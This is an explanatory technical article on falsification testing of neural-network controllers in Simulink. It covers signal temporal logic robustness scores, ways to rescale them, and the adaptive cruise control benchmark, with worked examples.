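# Falsification and testing of neural-network controllers in Simulink: the adaptive cruise, air-fuel and wind-turbine benchmarks

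## Neural controllers in a simulated feedback loop

Falsification is a method of testing control systems in simulation. Engineers write down a requirement, for instance that a car must keep a safe distance from the car ahead, and a program searches for circumstances in which the simulated car breaks it. Researchers developed the method for conventional controllers, whose formulas an engineer can read. Neural networks have begun to replace those formulas, and Song, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*, found so few public examples to study that they trained networks for nine industrial models themselves, among them a cruise control, an engine's fuel control and a wind turbine. ("Cyber-physical system" is the literature's term for a machine together with the computer that steers it.)

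### Plant, controller and loop

The plant is the physical system being controlled, such as a car, a turbine, or a room with an electric heater. Its state is whatever one must know about it now to predict how it will behave next. For a very simple room, that is the temperature. The controller is a program that reads the state at regular intervals and issues a command, which in this example sets the heater's output. The outdoor temperature also affects the room, but the controller cannot change it. Its course over the day is the input signal.

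A plant and its controller form a closed loop when each one's output feeds the other. Nejati, Gaaloul and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Model Testing and Model Checking for Finding Requirements Violations*, use a clothes dryer to explain how closed loops differ from open ones. A dryer on a timer is open-loop because it stops at the set minute even if the clothes are still wet. A dryer that monitors the clothes and stops once they are dry is closed-loop, and it copes better with unexpected conditions.

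Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Search-Based Repair of DNN Controllers of AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, write the loop as two relations. The controller C computes a command c(t) from the input signal u(t) and the plant's state y(t). The state of the plant M then changes at a rate that depends on its current value and the command: dy/dt = M(y(t), c(t)). Together, the controller and plant form a function that turns an input signal into an output signal, and falsification only requires the ability to run that function.

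### What a Simulink model is

Engineers most often draw and run such loops in Simulink, a MathWorks program. A Simulink model is a diagram of blocks joined by lines that carry signals. Each block represents a component or a calculation, and the relation between its input and output defines it completely. MathWorks' *Simulink Block Diagrams* gives the example of a bucket under a tap, a block whose input is the flow of water and whose output is the bucket's weight. Blocks can also have states, which Simulink updates as the simulation runs, and parameters, which the user sets beforehand. The weights of a trained neural network are parameters.

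A simulation advances in time steps. At each step, every block computes its output from its input, in an order that Simulink determines. Many components respond gradually. Switching on a heater, for example, changes the rate at which a room warms, so the model contains a differential equation. A numerical solver approximates the solution step by step, and smaller steps usually make the simulation more accurate but slower. Some solvers use a fixed step size, while others shorten the step when the state changes quickly. According to MathWorks' *Choose a Solver*, software that Simulink generates for a real device can use only a fixed step. Since every run is an approximation, a violation by a tiny margin is worth checking with a smaller step.

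According to Nejati and colleagues, more than 60% of engineers who simulate cyber-physical systems use Simulink, and it is the prevailing modelling language in the car industry. Its main attraction is that the design is executable, so engineers can test it long before any hardware exists. Kavak, Kilincceker and colleagues (2026), who worked with a manufacturer of ventilation systems, report in *Mutation Testing of Simulink Cyber-Physical System Models* that fixing a fault at this early stage costs 10 to 30 times less than fixing it later in development. Simulink can also generate code for the device from the model, so a fault in the model may end up in the product.

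### What the network computes

The neural controllers in this field are small. Most are feedforward networks, in which numbers pass through a series of layers in one direction. Layer i takes the vector x from the layer before, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of biases b, and applies a simple non-linear function σ to each entry:

xᵢ = σ(Wᵢ xᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

A common choice for σ replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The output layer computes the command as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's values.

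The network in MathWorks' *Imitate MPC Controller for Lane Keeping Assist*, for example, has 4,501 weights and biases. It takes six inputs: the car's sideways speed, its rate of turn, its distance from the middle of the lane, its angle to the lane, the previous steering angle and the curvature of the road. Three layers of 45 units lead to a single output, the steering angle, which two final layers limit to about 60 degrees in either direction. The network has no memory, so it needs any relevant information about the past as an input, such as the previous steering angle.

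### Imitation and reward

One way to obtain the network's weights is to train it to imitate a controller that already works. Two conventional designs are common. A PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative) multiplies the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change by separate factors and adds the results. Engineers tune these factors until the plant settles quickly without overshooting its target too far.

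Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the plant to predict the effects of possible series of commands over the next few moments. It picks the series with the best predicted result among those that keep speed, force and other quantities within their limits. It then carries out the first command, measures the new state and repeats the process.

To imitate the lane-keeping MPC, MathWorks' engineers generated random driving states, recorded the steering angle the MPC chose in each, and trained the network to reproduce those angles. On examples not used in training, the root-mean-square error was 0.025 radians, or about 1.4 degrees. They then simulated the car under the network's control, and its path closely followed the path under MPC. This simulation covered one random starting state and 30 time steps, which is enough for a demonstration but far too little for a safety case.

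Imitation can fail in ways that this error figure does not show. In MathWorks' *Imitate Nonlinear MPC Controller for Sliding Robot*, plain copying produced a network that failed to reproduce the controller's behaviour on some randomly generated data. The example corrected this with DAgger (data aggregation), which runs the partly trained network in the closed loop, computes the expert controller's action for each state the network reached, adds these actions to the training data, and trains the network again. This helps because the network's mistakes lead the plant into states that the expert would seldom visit. The resulting network matched the original controller closely and took 0.7 seconds to run a simulation that took 11.4 seconds with MPC. Speed is a common reason to replace a controller with a network, although the lane-keeping network was no faster.

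Deep reinforcement learning (DRL) needs no expert. The network acts on the simulated plant and receives a numerical reward at each step, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the total reward. Yusuf and Gaaloul (2025), in *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, stress that DRL needs no explicit model of the plant. The algorithm itself does not, but the trial and error takes place in a simulator, so the engineer still has to build a plant model.

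MathWorks' *Train DDPG Agent for Adaptive Cruise Control* is a complete case. (DDPG, deep deterministic policy gradient, is one of the standard DRL algorithms.) Every 0.1 seconds the network receives the difference e between a reference speed and the car's speed, the accumulated sum of that difference, and the speed itself. It answers with an acceleration c between −3 and 2 m/s². The reward is

r = b − 0.1e² − c²

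where c is the previous command and b is a bonus of 1 whenever the speed is within 0.5 m/s of the reference. Training runs for 500 episodes of up to 60 seconds, and the only thing about the traffic that changes at random between them is where the lead car starts.

The distance to the lead car does not appear in this formula, but it affects the reward through the reference speed. When the gap is shorter than the safe distance, the reference speed becomes the lower of the lead car's speed and the driver's chosen speed. In MathWorks' demonstration of the trained network, the gap falls below the safe distance after about 30 seconds and the car then follows the lead car's speed, as the reward encourages it to. The run is a success by the reward, but it violates a requirement that the gap must *never* be shorter than the safe distance. A high reward is therefore poor evidence that a controller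 meets a requirement that the reward expresses only roughly.

Conventional controllers often show their limits in the diagram, for example with a saturation block that cuts off any command above a maximum. Yusuf and Gaaloul (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Architectural Shift from Traditional to AI-Enabled Simulink Controllers*, looked for blocks of this kind in 62 Simulink controllers and found them in 32% of the conventional ones and 13% of the learned ones. The gap comes largely from two groups, since 8 of the 11 PID controllers had such blocks and none of the 23 DRL controllers did. The percentages overstate how general the pattern is, because the DRL models all share one template and the six MPC controllers, which also had no such blocks, handle limits inside their optimisation. Still, where a DRL controller respects a limit only because training penalised breaking it, an engineer cannot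 find that limit in the diagram and has to run the system to check it.

### Why engineers test the loop and not the network

Nobody knows the right command for each state, so the network cannot be tested alone by feeding it states and checking its commands, even though this would take much less computation. Lyu and colleagues make this point about controllers in general. An engineer can say whether the car kept its distance, but not whether an acceleration of 0.7 m/s² at one instant was correct. A network trained to imitate another controller can at least be compared with its teacher's command, but a different command may be just as safe, and the teacher may be wrong. He and Yang (2026), in *Learning from the Test*, face the same problem when they ask whether a DRL network's decisions are the best available, because there is no known optimum to compare them with. Testers therefore have to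 judge a whole run, and the pass-or-fail function in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) accordingly takes a complete trajectory as its argument.

Commands also act over time and come back to the controller as new states. The heated room shows how much this matters. Suppose that at each step the room keeps nine tenths of its temperature T, takes on a tenth of the outdoor temperature u, and gains c degrees from the heater:

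next T = 0.9T + 0.1u + c

With 0 °C outside, the command c = 2 holds the room at exactly 20 °C. The requirement is that the room never gets warmer than 20.5 °C. Now compare two controllers that both give the command 2.1 at 20 °C, so that both are off by 0.1. Controller A lowers its command by 0.4 for every degree above 20. Controller B has picked up a bad habit in training and raises its command by 0.2 for every degree above 20. Write d for the number of degrees above 20, and start at d = 0:

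| Controller | Closed loop | d over the first five steps | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | next d = 0.5d + 0.1 | 0.10, 0.15, 0.18, 0.19, 0.19 | settles at 0.2 |
| B | next d = 1.1d + 0.1 | 0.10, 0.21, 0.33, 0.46, 0.61 | keeps growing |

Both controllers score the same when their command is checked at 20 °C, but B breaks the requirement at the fifth step. Testing B at other temperatures would reveal its upward slope, but whether that slope is safe depends on the controller and the room together. In a draughty room that keeps only half of its excess warmth at each step, with the basic command adjusted to suit, the same slope lets the excess settle at a third of a degree, well within the limit.

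### Falsification, random testing and proof

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) defines falsification as the search for an initial state and an input signal that make a model violate its specification. In the basic procedure, a search algorithm proposes an input signal, the simulator runs the closed loop on it, and a monitor computes a score for how close the run came to a violation. The score is usually computed from a requirement written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing signals over time. The algorithm uses the scores so far to choose the next signal, and it stops when it finds a violation, called a counterexample, or reaches its simulation limit.

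The running example is a car with an automatic transmission that must not exceed a speed of 120 in the first 20 seconds. Applying full throttle early in the run and none afterwards gives a peak of 119.6 within that window, which is close enough to the limit to suggest where to search for a violation. Full throttle throughout gives 120.2, which violates the requirement. Controller A in the heated room is falsified in a similar way. It appeared safe at 0 °C, but if the outdoor temperature rises to 2 °C and stays there, the excess climbs from 0.2 to 0.4, 0.5 and then 0.55 degrees.

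Random testing also runs the closed loop on many signals, but it does not use near misses to guide the search. Song and colleagues first gave each of their systems 100 random input signals. Most of the systems never violated their hard safety requirements, and for every system at least one controller had no violations. They concluded that random sampling could not tell the controllers apart on safety and turned to falsification, which found violations in several of these systems. One advantage of random testing is that an engineer who knows how likely the various inputs are in real use can use uniform or representative samples to estimate how often the system will fail. Falsification gives no such estimate because it deliberately searches for failures.

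A proof covers every permitted signal at once. For Controller A, the proof takes one line: if the outdoor temperature never exceeds 1.5 °C and the excess is at most 0.5 now, then the excess at the next step is at most 0.25 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.5, and the same holds at every later step. No number of simulations could establish this. Such proofs are rarely possible for industrial models, however. Nejati and colleagues point out that exhaustive checking of systems with continuous dynamics is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case, and that real Simulink models contain third-party code and trigonometric or exponential functions that are hard for proof tools to translate. Falsification needs only a model that runs, but while it can find failures, it can't prove that there are none.

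A counterexample shows that the closed loop fails, but not which of the network's thousands of weights to change, and there is no line of code to correct. Engineers who find a violation therefore need to repair the network by altering it so that it passes the failing run without doing worse on the runs it already handled well.

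## How a simulated run is judged unsafe

A program that runs hundreds of simulations needs a requirement it can check by itself. "Keep a safe distance" is too vague, because it leaves open how far is safe, when the rule applies and whether a brief lapse counts. Falsification tools usually settle these points in signal temporal logic (STL). The score that the monitor then computes for a run is its robustness. A positive number means that the run satisfies the requirement, a negative number means that it violates it, and the size of the number gives the margin. (Robustness in this sense has nothing to do with a network's resistance to disturbed inputs.)

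### The logic and its scores

The smallest STL formula is an atom, an inequality f(x₁, …, xₙ) ≥ 0 about the signals at a single moment. "Speed at most 30" becomes 30 − speed ≥ 0. Larger formulas join atoms with "not", "and" and "until". A time window [a, b], counted from the present moment, limits how far ahead "until" applies. "Or", "eventually", "always" and "if … then" are shorthand for combinations of these.

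A plain true-or-false verdict gives a search little to work with. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, compare two signals that must rise above 10 within two time units whenever they drop below −10. Both do so, but one of them only barely, and a little noise makes it fail. Fainekos and Pappas therefore define a run's robustness as its distance from the nearest run with the opposite verdict, where the distance between two runs is their largest difference at any moment. That distance is hard to compute, so they also give rules that estimate it piece by piece. They wrote the rules for metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL. Donzé and Maler, in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, restated them for STL, with ρ(φ, t) for the robustness of formula φ at time t:

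| Formula | Meaning | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|---|
| f(x) ≥ 0 | atom | f(x(t)) |
| ¬φ | not φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ ∧ ψ | φ and ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| φ ∨ ψ | φ or ψ | the larger of the two |
| □[a,b] φ | always φ in the window | smallest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b |
| ◇[a,b] φ | eventually φ in the window | largest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b |
| φ U[a,b] ψ | φ holds until ψ does | largest value, over t′ in the window, of: the smaller of ρ(ψ, t′) and the lowest ρ(φ, t″) for t″ from t up to t′ |

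"If φ then ψ" means "not φ, or ψ", so its robustness is the larger of −ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t).

If a run's robustness is r, any other run in which every atom's f stays within |r| of its original value gets the same verdict. The true distance to a different verdict can be larger than |r|. In an example from Fainekos and Pappas, a signal stays at 0 and is required to be "between −1 and 2, or between −2 and 1". The signal could move by 2 before it failed, but each half of the requirement has a margin of only 1, so the rules give a robustness of 1. A robustness of exactly 0 doesn't determine the verdict, because the run is on the boundary.

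### A car-following run by hand

Take a car that must always keep a gap of at least 10 + 1.4 × speed metres and never exceed 30 m/s. In STL, over ten seconds:

□[0,10] ( gap − 10 − 1.4 · speed ≥ 0 ∧ 30 − speed ≥ 0 )

Suppose the simulator records three samples while the car closes in on slower traffic.

| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Speed (m/s) | Gap margin | Speed margin | Smaller margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
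| 0 | 60 | 28 | 60 − 49.2 = 10.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 45 | 24 | 45 − 43.6 = 1.4 | 6 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 35 | 20 | 35 − 38 = −3 | 10 | −3 |

"And" takes the smaller margin in each row, and "always" takes the smallest value in the last column. The robustness is −3, so the run violates the requirement. The car would have just satisfied it at the last sample with 3 metres more distance or a speed about 2.1 m/s lower.

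The score comes entirely from the sample at 10 seconds. It would still be −3 if the car had started with a gap of 100 metres, or had come within half a metre of a violation at 5 seconds. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use the term "critical time" for the moment that determines the score. In their speed-limit example, it is the 20th second, the last one in the window. The run that peaked at 119.6 within the window goes over 120 shortly afterwards, but this doesn't affect its score.

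The robustness of an "until" requirement can depend on how "until" is defined. Suppose the car must keep its gap until it has slowed to 22 m/s. By the third sample it is 2 m/s below that speed, and the lowest gap margin before that sample is 1.4, so Donzé and Maler's rule gives +1.4. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use a version in which the gap must still be long enough when the car has slowed down. The −3 in the third row then counts too, and the robustness becomes −2. The negative verdict is right here because, if gap and speed change evenly between the samples, the gap becomes too short after about 6.6 seconds and the car slows to 22 m/s only after 7.5.

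The discrepancy arises because the samples are five seconds apart, whereas simulators normally record far more often. Fainekos and Pappas give conditions under which a verdict on samples also holds for the continuous signal. The main one is that the signal must move between two samples by no more than the robustness computed from the samples. A run that passes narrowly can therefore still violate the requirement between samples.

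### Five kinds of requirement

Song and colleagues took the requirements for their nine industrial models from the models' documentation and sorted these requirements into five patterns. They gave each pattern its own measure for comparing controllers in their random tests.

| Pattern | Formula | Example for a car that follows another | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard safety | □ φ | the gap is never shorter than the safe distance | share of runs that satisfy it |
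| Soft safety | □ φ | the speed stays at or below the driver's chosen speed | average and largest deviation |
| Steady state | ◇ □ φ | at some point the gap becomes comfortable and stays so for a set time | share of moments in the steady state |
| Resilience | □ (φ → ◇ ψ) | whenever the gap stops being comfortable, it recovers within a second | share of disturbances followed by recovery |
| Liveness | ◇ φ | the car moves at some moment | share of runs that satisfy it |

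Hard and soft safety requirements have the same form but differ in what a violation means. A single violation of a hard requirement is a safety problem, whereas Song and colleagues use soft requirements to measure how far a controller strays from its target. For most of their plants, the soft requirement is that some error equals zero. No run meets this exactly, so a yes-or-no verdict would be useless.

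The steady-state pattern has two windows, one for when the good period may begin and one for how long it must last. For the cruise control these are 50 and 40 seconds. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) defines windows so that they are cut off at the end of the run. If the simulation stops at 50 seconds, a good period that begins at 49.9 seconds therefore has to last only a tenth of a second. Requiring the good period to begin within the first 10 seconds would leave room for the full 40 seconds. Song and colleagues' measure avoids the problem by counting moments, but it cannot distinguish one long steady period from many short ones.

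Resilience requires a signal to recover by a deadline, but standard robustness measures only how far it recovers, not when. A run in which the gap recovers by 2 metres just before the deadline scores the same as one in which it recovers by 2 metres at once and stays there. Donzé and Maler propose a second score, time robustness, which measures how much earlier or later events could happen without changing the verdict. A late recovery has low time robustness because a short delay would make it a violation.

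### Margins in different units

The score for the car-following requirement is the smaller of two margins, one in metres and the other in metres per second. Mixing units doesn't affect whether a run is judged unsafe, because the score is negative whenever either margin is. It does affect which of two safe runs appears closer to a violation, and the search relies on that ranking. Suppose run P has lowest margins of 4 m for the gap and 2 m/s for the speed, and run Q has 3 m and 5 m/s. P scores 2 and Q scores 3, so the search would explore inputs similar to P's. If speed is measured in km/h instead, the speed margins become 7.2 and 18 km/h. P then scores 4 and Q still scores 3, so the search would explore inputs similar to Q's.

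Zhang and colleagues call this the scale problem. Their example is a car whose speed must exceed 20 whenever its engine runs at over 4,000 revolutions per minute. The robustness at each moment is the larger of 4,000 − rpm and speed − 20. At 3,000 rpm the first term is 1,000, so no speed a car can reach affects the score. Measuring engine speed in revolutions per hour would make the mismatch worse. Zhang and colleagues say that this form of requirement, a trigger followed by a countermeasure, is the most common in industry, so the problem is hard to avoid.

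One part of a requirement can hide how close a run comes to violating another, even when the units agree. Suppose an engineer adds to the car-following requirement that acceleration must not exceed 2.5 m/s², although the car can manage only 2. No run can violate this part, but if the car accelerates fully at any point in a run, the acceleration margin falls to 0.5 and the whole score can be no higher. Among such runs, one that stays 1 metre clear of the safe distance scores the same as one that stays 30 metres clear.

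The requirement "always A and B" is equivalent to "always A" together with "always B", so an engineer can test the two parts separately, though this requires a second search. "Always A or B" can't be split this way, because it is violated only when A and B both fail at the same moment.

### Remedies and what they cost

Rescaling divides each margin by a typical range for its signal. With ranges of 100 m and 30 m/s, run P scores 0.04 and run Q 0.03, so Q is closer to a violation. If the engineer takes 20 m as the range for the gap instead, P scores 0.07 and Q 0.15, so P is closer. Rescaling takes little computation and makes the score independent of the units, but the engineer has to choose the ranges, and a poor choice misdirects the search as poor units do.

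Other remedies replace the minimum with a formula to which every margin contributes. A common smooth version for two margins x and y is −ln(e⁻ˣ + e⁻ʸ), which is close to the smaller margin when the two are far apart. It suits algorithms that follow gradients, but its sign can be wrong near zero. For example, two margins of 0.3 give −0.39, which falsely indicates a violation, so the monitor has to confirm any violation with the exact minimum. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues point out that the critical time also loses its clear meaning, because no single moment determines the score.

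Eddeland, Smallbone and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans*, test an additive score that keeps the verdict separate from the number and so never gets the verdict wrong. When both parts of an "and" hold, with margins x and y, the score is 1/(1/x + 1/y), the formula for two electrical resistors in parallel. "Always" extends this to all the samples in the window. Take ten samples one second apart:

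| Margins over ten samples | Minimum | Additive score |
|---|---|---|
| nine of 3, one of 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| eight of 3, two of 1 | 1 | 0.21 |
| nine of 30, one of 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.43 |

The second run twice comes close to violating the requirement, and only the additive score ranks it as worse than the first. However, the additive score misranks the third run. This run comes closest of all to a violation, but it gets the best additive score because it spends a long time well within the requirement. Eddeland and colleagues describe both effects. In their experiments, which score worked better depended on the model and the requirement.

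Averages over time have a similar weakness when used alone, because a long safe stretch can outweigh a short violation. They are more attractive for designing controllers. Lindemann and Dimarogonas (2016) include an average robustness in the objective that a model predictive controller minimises, which gives a quadratic program that can be solved efficiently as long as the requirement contains no "or". Averages can also express promptness. In *Hybrid System Falsification and Reinforcement Learning*, Eberhart and Sprunger present students with a version that scores an event higher the earlier it happens in its window.

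A third group of remedies avoids comparing unlike margins. Zhang and colleagues' program chooses one part of the requirement at a time and tries to violate it. They treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must find out which of several slot machines pays best. The payoff of a part is the drop in its robustness so far, relative to its own earlier values, so units cancel out. In their experiments, a change of units made almost no difference, and the method also outperformed Breach, a standard falsification tool, on existing benchmarks. However, it uses some simulations on parts that yield no violation. *Constrained Optimization for Hybrid System Falsification and Application to Conjunctive Synthesis* (Sato, Waga and Hasuo, 2021) instead uses constrained optimisation, which minimises one quantity while treating others as conditions to meet.

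QB-robustness (for "quantitative" and "Boolean") builds the same idea into the score. It computes a margin for one chosen atom and only true or false for the others. If the chosen atom in the engine example is the one about speed, any moment with the engine at 4,000 rpm or less scores +∞, because the requirement holds there whatever the speed. Every other moment scores speed − 20. The program therefore looks for low speeds at the moments when they would violate the requirement. But if no input tried so far takes the engine above 4,000 rpm, every run scores +∞ and the scores can't guide the search. The program then has to switch to the other atom, and finding out which atom works best uses up simulations.

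### Requirements met for the wrong reason

If a requirement lets a bad controller pass, changing the score doesn't help. Suppose the requirement is that the car must brake at 2 m/s² or harder within a second whenever the gap is under 20 metres. In the run worked by hand, the gap never fell below 35 metres, so the run satisfies the requirement with a robustness of 15. But the car slowed at only 0.8 m/s², and the run doesn't show whether it can brake harder.

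This score is still useful for a search, because it falls as the gap approaches 20 metres and so guides the search towards runs that test the brakes. Eddeland and colleagues strengthen the effect by multiplying the trigger's margin by a constant, which steers the optimiser to bring about the trigger first. If the trigger is an on-off signal such as a warning light, however, its margin takes only two values and cannot show the optimiser which way to move. A pass without the trigger is worthless as a measure of quality, so results for "if … then" requirements should state in how many runs the trigger occurred. Song and colleagues' resilience requirements are less exposed to this problem, because their trigger is the loss of the desired state, so a run without the trigger is one in which the system stayed in that state.

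A controller can also be judged safe because it does nothing. A car parked 50 metres behind a stationary one has a gap margin of 40 and a speed margin of 30, so it scores 30, the smaller of the two, while a car driving at 20 m/s can never score more than 10. A parked car also satisfies Song and colleagues' soft safety, steady-state and resilience requirements for the cruise control, provided the car ahead does not reverse, and only the liveness requirement rules it out.

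Song and colleagues conclude that none of their controllers achieved safety by being passive, because all of them passed the liveness test. The test is too weak to support that conclusion for the cruise control, where the car only has to reach 1 m/s at a single moment. A car already moving that fast when the simulation starts passes before its controller has done anything. A stricter test would require the car to come close to the driver's chosen speed within, say, ten seconds whenever the road ahead is clear.

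## The adaptive cruise control benchmark

Adaptive cruise control holds a car at the speed its driver has chosen and slows it down behind slower traffic. The version in Song and colleagues' collection comes from a Simulink model published by MathWorks, which several later studies of neural controllers also use. The model has only two cars, one input signal and one command, so it is possible to check by hand whether the controller is at fault for a violation. In some tests, the controller is not at fault.

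### Two cars in one lane

In MathWorks' *Adaptive Cruise Control System Using Model Predictive Control*, the controller drives the ego car, which follows a lead car in the same lane. A radar measures the gap between them and their relative speed. The input signal is the lead car's acceleration, and the controller outputs an acceleration command for the ego car.

The model describes each car by the transfer function 1/(s(0.5s + 1)), which is shorthand for a set of differential equations. With x for a car's position, v for its speed, a for its actual acceleration and c for the commanded one, they are:

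dx/dt = v

dv/dt = a

da/dt = 2(c − a)

The equation for a describes a lag, because the engine and brakes need time to respond. If a car moving at constant speed receives the command −3 m/s², it is slowing at 1.9 m/s² after half a second and at 2.6 m/s² after one second. From then on, it is about 1.5 m/s faster than a car whose brakes act immediately.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Ego car at the start | position 10 m, speed 20 m/s |
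| Lead car at the start | position 50 m, speed 25 m/s |
| Driver's chosen speed | 30 m/s |
| Spacing at standstill | 10 m |
| Time gap | 1.4 s |
| Limits on the ego car's command | −3 to 2 m/s² |
| Time between commands | 0.1 s |
| Length of the demonstration | 80 s |

The safe distance is 10 + 1.4 · v metres, where v is the ego car's speed, so it is 38 metres at 20 m/s and 52 metres at 30 m/s. The controller's target is the driver's chosen speed while the gap is at least that long, and the safe distance when the gap is shorter. The demonstration starts with a gap of 40 metres, 2 more than the safe distance, but the lead car is faster and pulls away at first.

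### The controllers and their inputs

MathWorks' original controller uses model predictive control. According to *Adaptive Cruise Control System*, MathWorks' reference page for the controller block, it plans 30 steps of 0.1 seconds ahead and treats the safe distance and the limits on speed and acceleration as constraints. This three-second horizon is short for a car that needs ten seconds to stop from 30 m/s. In the demonstration, where the lead car's acceleration follows a sine wave, the gap never falls below the safe distance, but falsification tools later found signals that violate this requirement.

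Neural controllers replace this block and also output an acceleration, but their inputs differ between studies. In *Verification of Closed-loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2019) kept the original controller's five inputs: the chosen speed, the time gap, the ego car's speed, the gap and the relative speed. Their networks have 3, 5, 7 or 10 hidden layers of 20 neurons. The networks on the project page *Benchmarks* receive only the gap, the relative speed and the ego car's speed. These three inputs are enough as long as the chosen speed and the time gap stay constant, but such a network could not respond if the driver chose a different speed.

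The network that MathWorks trained with DDPG lacks a more important input, the gap to the car ahead. All three of its inputs concern speed, and the reference speed stays at 30 m/s until the gap is already too short. At 20 m/s, gaps of 39 metres and 90 metres therefore produce the same inputs. Unless it always drives slowly, the network can't avoid breaking the gap requirement when it catches up with a slower car, because it can't detect that car in time. More training wouldn't help, since the fault is in the choice of inputs. Song and colleagues changed the reward for their own DRL controllers to penalise a gap below the safe distance.

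### One benchmark, several requirements

Studies that use the same two cars often use different requirements, even when their teams overlap. *AutoRepair* (Lyu, Song and colleagues, 2023) explains its repair method with a minimum gap of 5 metres but uses 10 metres in the formula for its experiments. *Search-Based Repair* (2024) adds the time gap. *SpectAcle* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for locating faulty weights, uses only the 10-metre minimum in its worked example. *Benchmarks*, which documents the systems for that method, includes the time gap and adds a requirement about recovery.

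| Where | Requirement (v = ego car's speed) | Gap needed at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues, *AutoRepair*, example | □ gap > 5 | 5 m |
| Lyu and colleagues, *SpectAcle*, example | □ gap ≥ 10 | 10 m |
| Lyu and colleagues, *AutoRepair*, experiments | □[0,50] (gap ≥ 10 ∧ v ≤ 30) | 10 m |
| Lyu and colleagues, *Search-Based Repair* | □[0,50] (gap ≥ 10 + 1.4v ∧ v ≤ 30) | 52 m |
| *Benchmarks*, recovery | □[0,45] (gap < 12 + 1.4v → ◇[0,5] gap ≥ 12 + 1.4v) | 54 m, regained within 5 s |

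A car travelling at 30 m/s, 20 metres behind another, satisfies the first three versions but falls 32 metres short of the fourth. The formula for the *AutoRepair* experiments also does not match its description, which defines the safe distance as the 10 metres plus the ego car's braking distance. A safety rate for this benchmark is hard to interpret without knowing which version the program checked.

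The condition v ≤ 30 causes a different problem. The driver's chosen speed is also 30, so a controller that holds it exactly on an open road has a speed margin of zero. Overshooting by one centimetre per second violates the requirement, even if the nearest car is 200 metres away. Once the ego car has reached its target speed, the robustness of the whole run can't be above zero, so the score no longer shows how the gap is developing. Engineers who find a counterexample should check whether the speed condition or the gap condition failed.

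The recovery requirement limits how long the gap may stay below a threshold, but not how far below it the gap may fall. A car passes if the gap drops 5 metres below the threshold for four seconds, but fails if the gap stays 10 centimetres below it for six. The stated goal of MathWorks' spacing mode is to settle at exactly the safe distance behind a slower car. Because the threshold is 2 metres above the safe distance, a controller that does this violates the recovery requirement even though it never violates the gap requirement.

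*Learning to falsify automated driving vehicles with prior knowledge* (2021) uses the time headway instead, which is the gap divided by the ego car's speed. While the car is following another, the headway must stay between a minimum and a maximum and eventually reach the desired value. The maximum rules out a car that stays safe by falling far behind. A minimum headway alone is lenient in slow traffic, however. At 5 m/s, a headway of 1.4 seconds is a gap of only 7 metres, whereas MathWorks' formula gives 17.

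### Liveness with "eventually" and with "always"

Song and colleagues' liveness requirement differs between their paper and their project website. The paper gives ◇[0,50] (v ≥ 1), which requires the car to be travelling at 1 m/s or more at some point. MathWorks' starting speed of 20 m/s already satisfies this, so even a controller that brakes to a standstill and stays there passes. The project website gives □[0,50] (v ≥ 1), which requires the car never to be slower than 1 m/s.

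With "always", that controller fails, but a good controller can fail too. Suppose the lead car has stopped permanently and the ego car is 20 metres behind, rolling towards it at 1 m/s. The safe distance at that speed is 11.4 metres, so the ego car can continue for 8.6 metres, which takes 8.6 seconds. After that, it has to violate either the liveness requirement or the gap requirement.

The choice also affects what it means that all of Song and colleagues' controllers passed. If they used the "always" version, no ego car came close to stopping in the random tests, which suggests that the random signals seldom or never brought the lead car to a lasting stop.

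### A violation no controller can avoid

Suppose a test starts with the ego car at 30 m/s, the lead car at 25 m/s and a gap of 55 metres. The safe distance is 52 metres, so the requirement holds with 3 metres to spare. The lead car now brakes at 3 m/s². The ego car does the same at the same instant, which is the hardest it can brake. Leave out the lag for the moment. Both cars lose speed at the same rate, so the ego car remains 5 m/s faster, and after t seconds:

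gap = 55 − 5t

safe distance = 10 + 1.4(30 − 3t) = 52 − 4.2t

margin = 3 − 0.8t

The margin becomes negative after 3.75 seconds. Gentler braking would leave the ego car faster and further forward at every later moment, so no controller, neural or conventional, could have done better. With a starting gap of 60 metres, the margin is 8 − 0.8t. It is still 1.3 metres when the lead car stops after 8.3 seconds, and the same manoeuvre stays safe.

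Full braking shortens the safe distance by 1.4 × 3 = 4.2 metres every second. If the lead car brakes just as hard, the margin shrinks whenever the ego car is closing at more than 4.2 m/s.

The lag makes matters worse. If both cars are cruising when they start to brake, the 55-metre test fails after 1.3 seconds, and even the 60-metre test fails after about 7.4. The smallest starting gap from which full braking succeeds also depends on the requirement:

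| Requirement | Brakes act at once | With the model's lag |
|---|---|---|
| no collision | 45.8 m | 48.3 m |
| gap above 5 m | 50.8 m | 53.3 m |
| gap at least 10 m | 55.8 m | 58.3 m |
| gap at least 10 + 1.4v | 58.8 m | 61.3 m |

### Feasible tests

A test consists of a starting state and an input signal. It is feasible for a requirement if some series of permitted commands would satisfy that requirement. The 55-metre test is feasible for a minimum gap of 5 metres and infeasible for one of 10. A counterexample from an infeasible test is a true violation, but it isn't evidence about the controller's quality, because no permitted commands could have prevented it. The usefulness of a counterexample therefore depends on which starting states and input signals the engineer allowed in the search.

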